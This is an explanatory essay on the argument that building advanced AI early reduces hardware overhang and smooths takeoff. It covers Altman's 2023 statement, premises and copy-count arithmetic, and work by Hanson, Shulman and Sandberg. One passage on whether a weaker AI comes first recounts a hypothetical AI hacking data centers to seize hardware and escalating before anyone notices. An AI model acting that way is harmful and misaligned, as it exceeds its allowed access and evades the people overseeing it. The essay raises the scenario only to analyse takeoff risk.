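# The argument that scaling AI early reduces hardware overhang and smooths takeoff

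## The argument and the ideas it rests on

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published a statement of the company's plans, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It divides the possible futures of advanced AI into four, according to whether the technology arrives soon or late and whether it then improves slowly or fast. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", in which advanced AI comes soon and then changes the world gradually. He thought an early arrival would help because developers would find it easier to coordinate with one another and because there would be "less of a compute overhang", meaning less computing power already available for the new systems to use.

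Defenders of the argument about computing power hold that developers should build advanced AI while chips are scarce and expensive. If it came later, they argue, a large stock of cheap hardware would already exist, which could lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The argument seems odd at first because it gives people who worry about AI a reason to want it sooner. Essays from 1994 and 2010 contain earlier versions, and the 1994 version is about computer emulations of human brains.

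### Compute, training and running

In AI, "compute" means computing power. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use the word for the processing power, hardware and capacity that developers need to build and run AI systems. Researchers measure compute by the number of calculations a set of chips performs. Physically, it consists of specialised chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity that powers them. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in September 2026 that growth in computing power drives progress in machine intelligence, a view the company had reached around 2017.

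A developer uses compute first to train a model and then to run it. During training, chips process an enormous amount of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers improve. Training a large model occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the model, also called inference, means using the finished model to answer a question or do a task, and one copy needs only a small fraction of the chips used in training. A finished model is a file that its owner can copy at almost no cost, so the number of copies running at any moment depends on how many chips the owner can get to run them.

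Chips can also move from one job to another. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) is an economic model of how a leading AI company might pace its work. In it, the company divides its compute among paying customers, research that makes models stronger, and research that makes them safer. All three use the same machines, so hardware that serves customers one day could, in principle, run a thousand artificial researchers the next.

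### Timelines and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no single definition. OpenAI uses the term for AI systems "that are generally smarter than humans", while Sarma and colleagues have in mind systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. In arguments about overhang, it usually means a system that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people.

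"Timelines" are estimates of how long it will be until AGI arrives, so short timelines mean an early date. These estimates vary widely. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that the central estimates from prediction markets and compute-based models were in the 2030s, the latest large survey of experts had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and some heads of leading AI companies expected AGI within one to four years.

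Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, describes a slow takeoff as one that lasts months or years and a fast one as lasting days or even hours. The chapter cites the researcher Paul Christiano, who says that even a slow takeoff would resemble the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed.

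Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much research on AI risk, published a more exact measure of takeoff speed. It measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. To reach either milestone, AI must be good enough to do the tasks, and there must be enough hardware to run a copy in place of every person now doing them. Takeoff speed by this measure therefore depends partly on the stock of chips.

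Speed is different from continuity, which is whether progress happens without jumps. A fast takeoff could still follow a smooth, predictable curve, and a slow one could contain surprises. Discussions of overhang tend to conflate the two, because a large stock of idle hardware could cause both a jump when the right software appeared and faster progress afterward. Altman's sentence mentions only speed, but elsewhere in the same statement OpenAI prefers a gradual transition to a sudden one, so it seems fair to read "slow" as covering both.

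### Overhang

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a reference page by a group that studies the future of AI, defines the term as a situation in which people can divert large quantities of hardware to running powerful AI systems as soon as the software exists. In the opposite case, the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so the first powerful systems would be costly and, for a time, rare.

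Suppose that one copy of the first AGI needs a thousand chips. In a world with two thousand suitable chips its owner can run two copies. In a world with two million, the very same software could run in two thousand copies on its first day, or in fewer copies that each think faster, if the software can make use of the extra chips. The overhang is the hardware beyond what the first system needs. (Writers sometimes speak of other overhangs too, for instance of data that no existing method can yet exploit. "Compute overhang" and "hardware overhang" mean the same thing.)

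As McAleese (2022) pointed out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, when the price of sufficient hardware falls, more organisations can afford to build a superhuman system, including small teams with no money for safety staff. More competitors would probably worsen the race and make coordination harder, and small laboratories are harder for inspectors to detect than large ones. In the worst case McAleese imagined, anyone could build such a system on a personal computer. Altman's two reasons are therefore connected, because on McAleese's account an overhang would itself make coordination harder.

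### The four combinations

Two dates (soon or late) and two speeds (slow or fast) give the table that Altman's sentence refers to.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timelines** | AGI arrives within years, while hardware is scarce, and more years pass before AI far exceeds people. Altman's safest quadrant. | AGI arrives within years and far exceeds people almost at once. There is little time to prepare before it or during it. |
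| **Long timelines** | AGI arrives after decades, and years more pass before AI far exceeds people. This future has the most time in it overall. | AGI arrives after decades of possible preparation, but once the dangerous systems exist there is almost no time to study them. |

If time were all that mattered, long timelines with a slow takeoff would be the best of the four combinations, and people who prefer short timelines with a slow takeoff can agree with that. The dispute is over which combinations are achievable. According to the overhang argument, each year of waiting adds to the hardware available when AGI arrives, so waiting is likely to move the world from the slow-takeoff column of the table to the fast-takeoff column. The argument favors starting early because that makes a slow takeoff more likely.

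### The premises

Altman gave his reasoning about compute in half a sentence. The full argument needs six premises when applied to a company deciding how fast to go.

1. The computing power available to AI grows with time.
2. If AGI arrives later, more unused hardware awaits it.
3. Unused hardware makes takeoff faster.
4. A slower takeoff is safer, and by enough to repay the time lost before it.
5. Speeding up AI now brings AGI earlier without enlarging the stock of hardware or quickening later progress.
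6. A single developer can bring this about.

For the growth in compute (premise 1), Gan cites an estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, and applies a similar rate to the total compute that a leading company owns. That total at time *t* is K(t) = K₀e^(Gt), where K₀ is the starting amount and G is the growth rate. If it doubles every six months, it grows fourfold in a year and eightfold in eighteen months. In the model, the company's research decisions do not affect G. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same model, concludes that a laboratory that slows down or pauses reaches each later level of capability with more compute than it otherwise would have.

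Hardware growth leads to unused hardware (premise 2) because it compounds. Suppose that in 2030, running one copy of the software for AGI would take every suitable chip in the world. If compute grows fourfold a year and that software isn't developed until 2033, the world will be able to run 64 copies. The example assumes that AGI is software-limited, meaning that the knowledge of how to build it is the last thing missing. If hardware were the last thing missing, AGI would arrive as soon as there were enough chips to run it, and few would be left over.

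Gan derives a related result for a company's research. A company that starts a development path τ months late has e^(Gτ) times as much compute at each stage, so it can follow the path at the original pace with a share of its compute that is smaller by the same factor. In Gan's scenario, a company on schedule uses half its compute to make models stronger. One that starts a year late needs only an eighth, which frees three eighths of a much larger total. Gan would have the company put the freed chips into safety research, whereas those who fear an overhang expect the spare hardware to go into more or faster AI.

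Several writers have treated plentiful hardware as a cause of rapid takeoff (premise 3). *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) lists three routes to a "hard" takeoff, an older name for a fast one. An AI system might find abundant hardware already available, rapidly develop faster hardware, or rapidly develop smarter software. Each route also has a slower version, which for hardware is a system gaining machines little by little. According to a footnote, this may not happen, because a system that could get more hardware than its designers intended could probably get much of the world's supply at once.

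Premise 4 is that a slower takeoff is safer, and that the added safety outweighs the preparation time lost by bringing AGI forward. OpenAI wrote that "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe", and Altman explained that researchers would have longer to solve the safety problem by experiment and society would have longer to adapt. CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. A developer who discovers one today can fix the fault in the next version, but in a fast takeoff the developer might have to find every such fault in advance. On the lost preparation time, McAleese guessed, with much uncertainty, that each year of research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by about one percentage point. If that is right, the slower takeoff has to lower the risk by more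 than about one point for each year AGI is brought forward.

Premise 5 concerns the side effects of starting early. CeSIA describes an investment feedback loop, in which AI plays a larger part in the economy, investors put more money into it, and developers can buy more compute to train the next models. It also describes a second loop, in which AI systems help improve algorithms and chip designs, which speeds up the development of their successors. An early start shrinks the overhang only if, even with these loops, the hardware stock when AGI arrives is smaller than it would otherwise have been. The loops must also speed up the later stages by less than the early start was supposed to slow them. Much may depend on what a developer speeds up, since a better algorithm, a larger budget and a new chip factory affect the hardware stock differently.

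The last premise is that one company's hurrying changes what happens. Without it, the claim that reaching AGI sooner would be good for the world gives that company no reason to hurry. McAleese's version depends less on any single company. It calls for large, well-funded laboratories as a group to invest heavily in hardware, so that one of them, rather than a small newcomer, builds the first superhuman system.

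Premises 1 to 3 also appear in a related debate about whether pausing AI development would lead to a jump in capabilities once work resumed. Someone could believe that it would and still think it a bad idea to develop AI faster than today.

### Two conclusions

People who accept the premises to different degrees reach very different conclusions about what a company may do.

The weak conclusion is that a smaller overhang offsets part of the harm of speeding up. A company that brings AGI a year closer leaves everyone a year less to prepare, but it may give some of that time back by making takeoff longer. This conclusion holds even if the premises about unused hardware are only partly true and the gain in safety is smaller than the loss.

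The strong conclusion is that speeding up is good on balance. It requires the time gained later to be worth more than the time lost now, which is the more demanding half of premise 4. It also requires premise 5 to hold well enough that new chip factories do not erase the benefit. Either conclusion applies to one company's decisions only if premise 6 also holds.

Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, took the weak position in 2023. He argued that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later, which offsets much of the apparent harm of acceleration but does not make acceleration good. But he thought faster progress had probably been good on balance until around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. McAleese is also close to the weak position. He considered an overhang undesirable and thought heavy early spending on hardware by the big laboratories might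 help, but warned that the net effect on risk "could easily be negative" because AGI would come sooner. He suggested slowing hardware progress instead.

The strong position is harder to attribute to a named author. Altman's sentence is the best-known statement that points towards it, but he ranked possible futures and did not explicitly call for haste. In the same document, OpenAI foresaw that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute for new models. Opponents have stated the strong position most bluntly. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, attributes it to "some people concerned about the dangers of AI" over the past decade or so. According to the page, these people wanted to advance AI as quickly as possible,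 so that the smartest systems would always need nearly all of the world's computing hardware and no single breakthrough could release thousands of very fast ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument, and they name Altman as the executive who took it up in 2023.

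## Why unused hardware would make the arrival of advanced AI sudden

According to premise 2, more hardware will be sitting unused if AGI arrives later, and according to premise 3, unused hardware makes takeoff faster. Both premises depend on how many copies of the first AGI its owner could run on the day it appears. That number is N = C/r, where C is the computing power available and r is the computing power needed to run one copy.

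C depends on how much money people spend on chips and on price-performance, the amount of computing each dollar buys. The number of copies therefore rises when budgets grow, when chips get cheaper, or when software needs fewer calculations to do the same work.

### Counting the copies

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and the price-performance of chips doubles every two years. In year 0, the budget becomes large enough to buy the chips to run one copy of an AGI, but nobody works out how to write the software until year 10. By then price-performance has doubled five times, so the same budget runs 2⁵ = 32 copies, rather than the one it would have run if the software had been ready in year 0.

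Better algorithms can make the number much larger. While researchers look for the missing piece, they also learn to get the same results from fewer calculations, and much of that knowledge would probably carry over to the AGI. The last column of this table assumes that such savings halve, every two years, the computing power one copy needs.

| Years from first affordable to arrival | Copies if only chips improve | Copies if chips and algorithms improve |
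|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 8 | 64 |
| 8 | 16 | 256 |
| 10 | 32 | 1,024 |

Faster work on algorithms can also bring AGI forward. If researchers made ten years of progress in five, the software would be just as efficient when AGI arrived, but chips would have had only five years to get cheaper. The budget would pay for about 180 copies instead of 1,024. This shrinks the part of the overhang that comes from waiting for cheaper hardware but leaves the part due to efficient software unchanged.

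By the same arithmetic, more copies could mean a faster takeoff. By Open Philanthropy's measure, takeoff ends only when there is enough hardware to run AI in place of every person doing cognitive work. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,024 copies would be enough and that only chips improve. The budget will cover 1,024 copies in year 20, whenever the software arrives, so each year of delay in AGI shortens takeoff by a year. Takeoff lasts twenty years if AGI arrives in year 0 and ten if it arrives in year 10. If AGI arrives in year 20, all the necessary chips already exist.

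That one-for-one exchange is the strongest version of the overhang argument. It assumes that only hardware limits the spread of AI once the software exists, and that the first AGIs do not speed up work on chips or on their own software.

Even a very early AGI would probably not start as a single copy. *If Anyone Builds It* points out, against the overhang argument, that the training chips become free to run large numbers of copies when training ends. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4, its 2023 model, on about 10,000 GPUs (the chips most used for AI) and that the model could run on about 8. On those figures, the training hardware alone could run 1,250 copies. The reader added that a model three times as large needs nine times as much computing power to train but only three times as much to run. Such a model would therefore leave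 enough hardware for 3,750 copies.

These figures are rough, and an AGI that reasoned at length about each task might need much more hardware per copy. Still, they weaken the claim that few chips would be left over if hardware were the last thing missing. That claim assumes that running the system is the hard part. If training is harder, AGI arrives when a developer has enough hardware to train it, which is also enough to run many copies. According to a comment on AI Impacts' blog, one training run could take the world from nobody having a capability to anyone with the model file running many copies. Building AGI early would not prevent this, though it could keep the number of copies lower than after years of further growth in hardware.

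### Three meanings of "overhang"

So far "overhang" has meant spare hardware for running copies, but people who argue about it often mean something else. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI strategy, asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got several different answers, as he reported in *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023). The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this was useless as a concept, because with good enough methods a developer could train such an AI on very little hardware. A claim that there is "enough" hardware has no clear meaning until someone specifies the software. (The same is true of "first affordable" in the example above, which assumes a particular design that nobody had yet written.)

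Three more useful meanings appear in the debate, and they give different answers to the question of whether an earlier AGI means less overhang.

AI Impacts uses "hardware overhang" to mean how many copies of an AGI could run when it arrives, which the formula above measures. If software was the last thing missing, an earlier AGI means fewer copies. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg analysed this case in 2010. Stein-Perlman pointed out that forecasters should look at how much hardware a laboratory is using and how much it could use, not at the global supply. Chips in other companies' data centers add to the overhang only if the AGI's owner can rent, buy or steal them, or if the chips' owners get the software too.

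In *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman preferred to define overhang as the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more compute for training. He proposed measuring it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If the largest training run so far used 10²⁶ calculations and a laboratory could quickly arrange one using 10²⁸, the overhang would be two orders of magnitude.

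An early AGI does not necessarily mean less overhang of this kind. The overhang stays small when developers already train on nearly as much hardware as they can get, which they could do in any decade. An early arrival might even indicate a large overhang. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post described a scenario in which timelines are very short because current algorithms, with some obvious changes, would already produce AGI at less than the scale of a Manhattan Project. The developer of the first AGI could then still train a much bigger one.

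How quickly a developer could use that room is uncertain. Stein-Perlman asked how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it with the same amount of compute in 2018. If it would have been much weaker, hardware is of limited use without the knowledge gained from building each generation of models. He expected a training run of 10²⁸ calculations to go better for a laboratory that had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, but did not know by how much. The more that experience matters, the less idle chips can produce a sudden jump by themselves.

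**Room for more efficient designs.** The same commenter proposed a third meaning of overhang, which applies after AGI exists. The first AGI will probably use its hardware inefficiently, and AI systems may then help find much better designs. The overhang in this sense is the difference in intelligence between the first AGI and a later design trained with the same amount of compute. The commenter thought it "quite straightforward" that shorter timelines would make this overhang smaller, and suggested that Altman might have meant this kind.

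Whether that is right depends on why AGI came early. Suppose AGI appears when the compute used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of its software, reaches a fixed level. A developer who reaches that level with a tenth of the compute must have software ten times as efficient, which leaves a tenth as much room for improvement before the best possible design. An early AGI built on scarce hardware would then have a smaller overhang, as the commenter said. But a developer could also get there early by spending ten times as much on chips and using cruder software, which would leave more room for improvement.

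The remaining room for improvement could be very large in either case. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, and a human about as much as a large light bulb. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since a data center trains models or serves many users at once, but even one copy of a model running on eight GPUs draws far more power than a brain. If AI systems could quickly close much of that gap, any shortage of chips when advanced AI arrives might not last long.

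Altman did not say which meaning he had in mind. His claim has the clearest support if he meant the number of copies that could run when advanced AI arrives, because hardware does accumulate before the software exists. But a large number of copies on the first day does not by itself mean a sudden change in what AI can do.

### Would a slightly weaker AI have come first?

Participants in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), an online discussion for people working on AI safety, disagreed about this last step. One objected that before any AI becomes powerful by using spare hardware, a slightly weaker AI will have used the same hardware a little earlier, perhaps with somewhat worse algorithms or less training data. The spare chips would already be running the weaker system when the stronger one arrived, so an overhang alone would not produce a jump.

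The earlier example can illustrate this objection. Suppose that only chips improve, and that in year 9 a developer releases a system that does 90 percent of what an AGI can do and needs the same hardware. The budget is enough to run about 23 copies of it. A year later the AGI arrives, and the budget is enough to run 32 copies. A count of AGI copies alone would go from zero to 32 in a day, but the world already had 23 copies of a system that was almost as good.

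AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes nearly the same objection and explains why it should apply to software in general. Almost every product takes much more work to develop than to copy, and a new audio player can spread to millions of computers as soon as it is finished. This causes no great jump in how well people can play music, because those computers already had a slightly worse player. AI Impacts concluded that easy copying can amplify a jump with another cause, but that it is hard to see how copying could create one. It applied the same reasoning to the hardware left over from training.

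Another participant in the 2019 discussion replied that the objection leaves out the reason people worry about overhang. If software is the bottleneck for AGI, a conceptual insight could suddenly show researchers how to use hardware they already have. The slightly earlier AI would either lack that insight and be too weak to exploit the spare hardware, or have it and cause the jump itself, because it would have a large advantage over everything before it.

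The reply works if the insight is a single step that takes AI most of the way. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes such a world, where one key insight turns AIs from "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into something truly intelligent. But an insight can also work badly at first. Researchers may need years to find out how to train a new kind of system and which tasks it suits, and meanwhile each version would be only somewhat better than the one before. The first versions would then lack the decisive advantage assumed in the reply.

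The two sides disagree less about hardware than about how often software improves in very large steps. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the previous rate arrive in one advance. It found that jumps of more than about ten years are rare on measures people care about, and had verified around five in the history of technology. It also considered whether intelligence is an exception because it rests on one simple algorithm. Evolution seems to have found human intelligence fairly quickly, and some people think the mental moves needed to play Go are most of what other intellectual work requires. AI Impacts found this argument weak, since people have invented many simple things without causing such jumps, but it regarded the question as open.

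The historical record is good evidence against expecting a huge jump by default, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that might do research itself, and it cannot rule out a rare event. The essay *takes on takeoff* also points out that almost every idea builds on an earlier one, but it is hard to tell beforehand which ones will lead to the idea that works. A predecessor to the crucial method might therefore exist, perhaps in a paper that few people have read, without running on many chips or giving anyone a warning. The objection holds only if somebody thought the weaker system was worth running on a large scale.

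A jump might also come without a single great insight, if AI crosses a threshold in what it can do in the world. The 2019 discussion began with a proposal that an AI could hack into a data center, use the hardware there to become more capable, and then break into better-protected ones. Few AIs below some level of skill would try this, because they would almost certainly be caught. A small software improvement that took an AI past that level would let it keep going and hugely increase the hardware under its control. In the formula, C itself would jump. One participant recalled an argument, which they thought came from Christiano, that slightly weaker AIs would already have broken into the easy targets. Another wondered whether an AI could take a second data center before anyone noticed the attack on the first.

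If Anyone Builds It also expects thresholds, but uses them as a reason not to hurry. Intelligence rose gradually from chimpanzee level to human level over many generations, yet much too fast for other animals to adapt. If AI has a similar threshold, a system that needs a large share of the world's chips might cross it and then find ways to run a thousand better systems on the same hardware. Thresholds therefore make a sudden takeoff more plausible and scarce hardware less certain to prevent one.

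Unused hardware can cause a jump only if software improves in one large step, after the hardware needed to run it has become cheap and before that hardware is running something nearly as good. If software improves in many small steps, spare chips let each new version spread quickly, and progress can be as fast as researchers can improve the software. That may well be faster than a takeoff that has to wait for new chips, so premise 3 can still be partly true even though there is no sudden jump.

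This creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to prevent the jump by scaling up known methods. If those methods need only more compute to reach AGI, then hardware is the bottleneck, and there is no surplus of chips that a breakthrough could suddenly put to use. If AGI requires a breakthrough, larger training runs bring it closer only to the extent that they help researchers find that breakthrough.

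## The first versions, from brain emulation to AI

Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) applied the overhang argument to copies of human brains long before anyone applied it to language models. Hanson had spent nine years in AI research and thought that designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest problems people would ever face. If so, computers could match a brain's processing power well before anyone knew how to program them to think like one. He suggested that in the meantime scientists might learn to take a brain apart, record the state and connections of each small unit, and run a model of the whole on a computer. The model would behave like the original person, although nobody would understand how it thought. Hanson called this an "upload", but later writers usually call it a whole brain emulation.

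### Why Hanson wanted to hurry

A copy of an upload who had trained as a lawyer would need no legal training of its own. Hanson expected some uploads to agree to be copied as long as a copy could earn enough to find its life worth living, so wages would fall close to the lowest that any such upload would accept. The number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build computers and bodies for them, if someone paid for them. Total wealth would rise, and he thought almost everyone could benefit if people held shares in many parts of the economy beforehand.

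Hanson worried that the gains might be divided unevenly among the uploads. If scanning a new brain cost far more than copying an existing upload, or if computers were so cheap that even the first uploads ran very fast, the first few would have a great advantage over later ones. He described uploads that lived about 260 times as fast as people, so each would gain about 260 years of experience in a calendar year. Billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might then take almost every job.

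If politicians banned or restricted uploading, computers would keep improving in the meantime, making it cheaper each year to copy an upload and run it fast. When the ban ended, or another country went ahead, the first uploads would have an even larger head start. Hanson thought the change might also be more sudden, because the technologies that support uploading would be more mature. He thought a sudden change carried a greater risk of military and social instability. He concluded that people should not try to delay uploading, and he asked those who develop technology to consider speeding it up, "so that the transition is less sudden when it comes".

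Hanson reached the strong conclusion that haste is good on balance, but he had less to weigh against it than people who worry about AI do. He thought uploads accepted as members of society were no more likely to seize power than short people were to rise up one night and kill the tall. On that view, an earlier date would not cut short any research on how to control them. He advised readers to diversify their investments and help build institutions that would share the gains. Both take time, but he did not weigh that time against the benefit of a smoother change.

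In a footnote, Hanson wrote that delay would probably have the opposite effect on nanotechnology, specifically on assemblers, machines that would build objects atom by atom. If assemblers came later, ordinary factories would have improved in the meantime and would not be so far behind, so the change would be less sudden. But if engineers designed products for assemblers ahead of time, he wrote, the first assembler might cause a more sudden change.

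Waiting has opposite effects on uploads and assemblers. Computers improve in the meantime, which makes uploads more powerful when they arrive. Factories improve too, and because they do the same job as assemblers, they leave less for assemblers to change. Both effects apply to AI. More chips make an AGI more powerful on arrival, but weaker AI systems do some of the same work as an AGI, and a delay gives people time to improve those systems and get used to them. Waiting could therefore make the arrival of AGI less disruptive even as the stock of chips grows. Hanson's argument alone is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

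His argument also fits uploads better than it fits AI. He thought that an upload of slightly too low quality would probably go mad, so there might be no useful earlier version to run on the spare computers. Weaker AI systems are useful, and people already run them on a large scale. Nobody could easily redesign an upload to need less hardware either, because nobody would understand how it thought. A shortage of computers would therefore limit the number of uploads until factories built more computers. It would limit the number of AGIs less if developers, or the AGIs themselves, could find ways to run the same software on fewer chips.

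### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

Sixteen years after Hanson's essay, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg made a similar argument about AI in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). Shulman worked with the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and Sandberg was a researcher at Oxford. By "singularity" they meant the upheaval that might follow if AI systems began to design better AI systems, which would then design still better ones. This process is also called an intelligence explosion.

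They started from a forecast by several well-known AI researchers that processing power greater than a human brain's would become cheap within a few decades, and that the software for human-level AI would probably follow within another two decades. Human-level AI would then probably exist before 2060. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about the paper, Sandberg (2010) gave a slightly slower version that allows thirty years for the software and ends with an intelligence explosion by 2070.

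Critics usually attack the claim that cheap hardware will soon lead to the right software. Sandberg thought the link was real but weak in many fields. Better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software had often brought larger gains. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and twenty times as many people worked in computer science, yet the intelligence of AI had not grown nearly as much. He suggested that progress might depend on rare insights that have to come in sequence. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot beat a thousand people working for ten, because researchers have to see the result of one experiment before designing the next.

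That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2010. Developers have since gained a great deal by training on more chips, so Sandberg's case for a pure software bottleneck is weaker now.

The new part of the argument was about how much hardware would be left over. Sandberg assumed that an AI's effective intelligence would be proportional to the hardware its owner could give it, whether the owner used that hardware for speed, greater ability or more copies.

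- If the software is fairly easy, human-level AI arrives about as soon as anyone can afford to run it. It runs on one of the largest computers in the world, and its developers have little left over for a second copy. Any intelligence explosion can at first grow only about as fast as hardware does.
- If the software is hard, chips go on improving for years after they are good enough. When somebody finally has the last insight, the owner can run many copies, or very fast ones, almost immediately. An intelligence explosion could then be rapid.

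So the more optimistic someone is about software, the more they should expect an early, gradual explosion rather than a late, sharp one. Sandberg considered a sharp explosion dangerous because most societies would be unprepared and there would be little time to make the AI docile. The first to build the AI would also gain so much that competitors would be tempted to compromise on safety.

He added that it seemed hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth explosion. That seems too strong, because hardware could still be the last thing missing at a late date if human-level AI needs far more computing power than people expect, or if chips improve more slowly than they used to.

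The forecast that early AI would lead to a gradual explosion is also open to doubt. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, AI systems able to do all AI research could plausibly make software progress faster and faster even if the amount of hardware stayed the same. The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the idea of an intelligence explosion altogether. If he is right, a large overhang would still mean a sudden supply of artificial workers, but they would not make themselves vastly more intelligent.

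### Expecting a gradual takeoff and causing one

Even if Shulman and Sandberg's forecast is right, it doesn't show that a developer can make takeoff gradual by building AGI early. Early arrival could be a sign of a gradual takeoff without causing it, just as a one-day hospital stay is probably a sign of a mild illness, but sending every patient home after one day would not make their illnesses mild.

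Let H be the year in which a developer can first afford the chips to run an AGI, and S the year in which the software is ready. AGI arrives in the later of the two years, T = max(H, S). If the budget is fixed and price-performance doubles every two years, as before, the developer can run N = 2^((T − H)/2) copies on arrival.

Suppose H is 2040. The software is ready in 2035 in an easy world and in 2060 in a hard world. The table shows what happens in each world if developers finish the software four years sooner.

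| | Easy world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival without hurry | 2040, with 1 copy | 2060, with 1,024 copies |
| Arrival if the software is ready four years sooner | 2040, with 1 copy | 2056, with 256 copies |

A forecaster who knows about these two worlds and hears that AGI arrived in 2040 can infer that its developer can run one copy, not a thousand. But a developer cannot turn the hard world into the easy one by hurrying. In the hard world, bringing S forward by four years cuts the number of copies to a quarter, which still leaves 256. In the easy world it changes nothing, because the software was already going to be ready before the chips. If developers brought H forward by four years instead, AGI would arrive no sooner in the hard world, and they would be able to run 4,096 copies.

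If AGI arrives early, that might also be evidence that the software needed only many small improvements, each in use before the next one came, rather than a great insight. That would be another reason to expect a gradual takeoff. Again, though, developers could not bring this about by hurrying, because hurrying would not make a large final step any smaller.

Sandberg is more careful about this than the title of his post suggests. His policy ideas are for people who already think a late, sharp explosion is likely. He wanted researchers to check the analysis, and he thought institutions might prepare for an unexpected breakthrough by limiting arms races, or perhaps even by slowing the improvement of chips. He doubted that such institutions would last, because few people would pay for protection against something that seemed unlikely. The remaining option was to hurry, either by trying to remove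 the software obstacles to AI now or by trying to get brain emulation working first.

In Sandberg's own pessimistic case, the software obstacles are hard to remove. If ten thousand researchers cannot do in a year what a thousand can do in ten, extra money and staff will not speed up the software much. Sandberg admitted that removing the obstacles was presumably very hard, since otherwise somebody would have done it. Haste would therefore reduce the overhang most when software is the bottleneck, which is also when it is least likely to work.

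Sandberg was more hopeful about emulation than about AI. He thought hardware might be the main obstacle to emulation, and that people could speed things up immediately by working harder on scanning and neuroscience. If hardware is the last obstacle, better scanning cannot make emulation arrive earlier. But it can ensure that scanning is ready when the computers are, so that no surplus of hardware builds up, which would still be useful on Sandberg's argument. He warned, however, that researchers might get stuck on the neuroscience, and then emulation would have the same overhang problem as AI.

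### A simulation of what comes last

Four years later, Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) estimated how often that might happen. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios by drawing uncertain quantities at random, then counted how often each outcome occurred. The quantities included how finely a computer must simulate a brain, how much a project could spend on computing (between a million and a billion dollars), and how the price of computing would change. In each scenario, serious research on scanning began within thirty years, and scanning and neuroscience then took varying amounts of time. Emulation arrived once hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready.

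Hardware was the last to be ready in 56 percent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. If emulation arrived at all, it had an even chance of arriving before 2064. In a fifth of the scenarios it never arrived, because computers never became good enough.

Sandberg measured the surplus hardware by how many emulations a million dollars could run when emulation first became possible. He thought emulations would start to compete with human workers at about one per million dollars. When hardware came last, the number was always between a thousandth and one, because the project had to spend its entire budget on running a single emulation. When scanning or neuroscience came last, the number was below a thousand in the most typical scenarios, but at least several billion in the top quarter and at least 10¹⁶ in the top tenth. The most extreme surpluses arose when brains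 turned out simpler than expected and the breakthrough came after computers had improved for a long time. Sandberg was unsure how plausible these surpluses were.

The hardware-limited scenarios would also give society more warning. Researchers would emulate small animals first, and they would obviously need only larger computers to emulate people. If neuroscience came last, a breakthrough could follow a long period in which the field seemed to make no progress and most people stopped paying attention. Energy needs might slow things down further in the early hardware-limited cases. In some scenarios a single emulation needed more electricity than the world was producing, though the model did not include energy costs.

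These results agree with the idea that emulation would be gradual if hardware were the last obstacle. The dates are harder to reconcile with the slogan that early is softer. Sandberg reported that the hardware-limited scenarios tended to come later than the others. Someone who trusted the model and learned that emulation had arrived early should therefore have been more worried about a surplus. (In his closing discussion he put it differently, and said only that the scanning-limited scenarios tended to be earlier than the other two kinds.)

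Sandberg explained the pattern partly by his assumption that research would start within thirty years and by the range of times he allowed for it to succeed, which put many of the scanning and neuroscience breakthroughs fairly early. He also assumed that progress in computing would eventually level off. In a few scenarios, computers barely became powerful enough before it did, which pushed the hardware-limited dates far into the future.

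A more general reason is that AGI or emulation arrives in the later of the years H and S, so a late arrival can mean either late software or late hardware. The 2010 argument assumes that the hardware date is roughly predictable and the software date is very uncertain, in which case a late arrival usually means late software and a large hardware surplus. In the simulation, the hardware date was extremely uncertain too. Sandberg's 90 percent range for how much computing a dollar would buy in 2100 covered about 37 orders of magnitude. Late arrivals were therefore often due to late hardware, which left no surplus.

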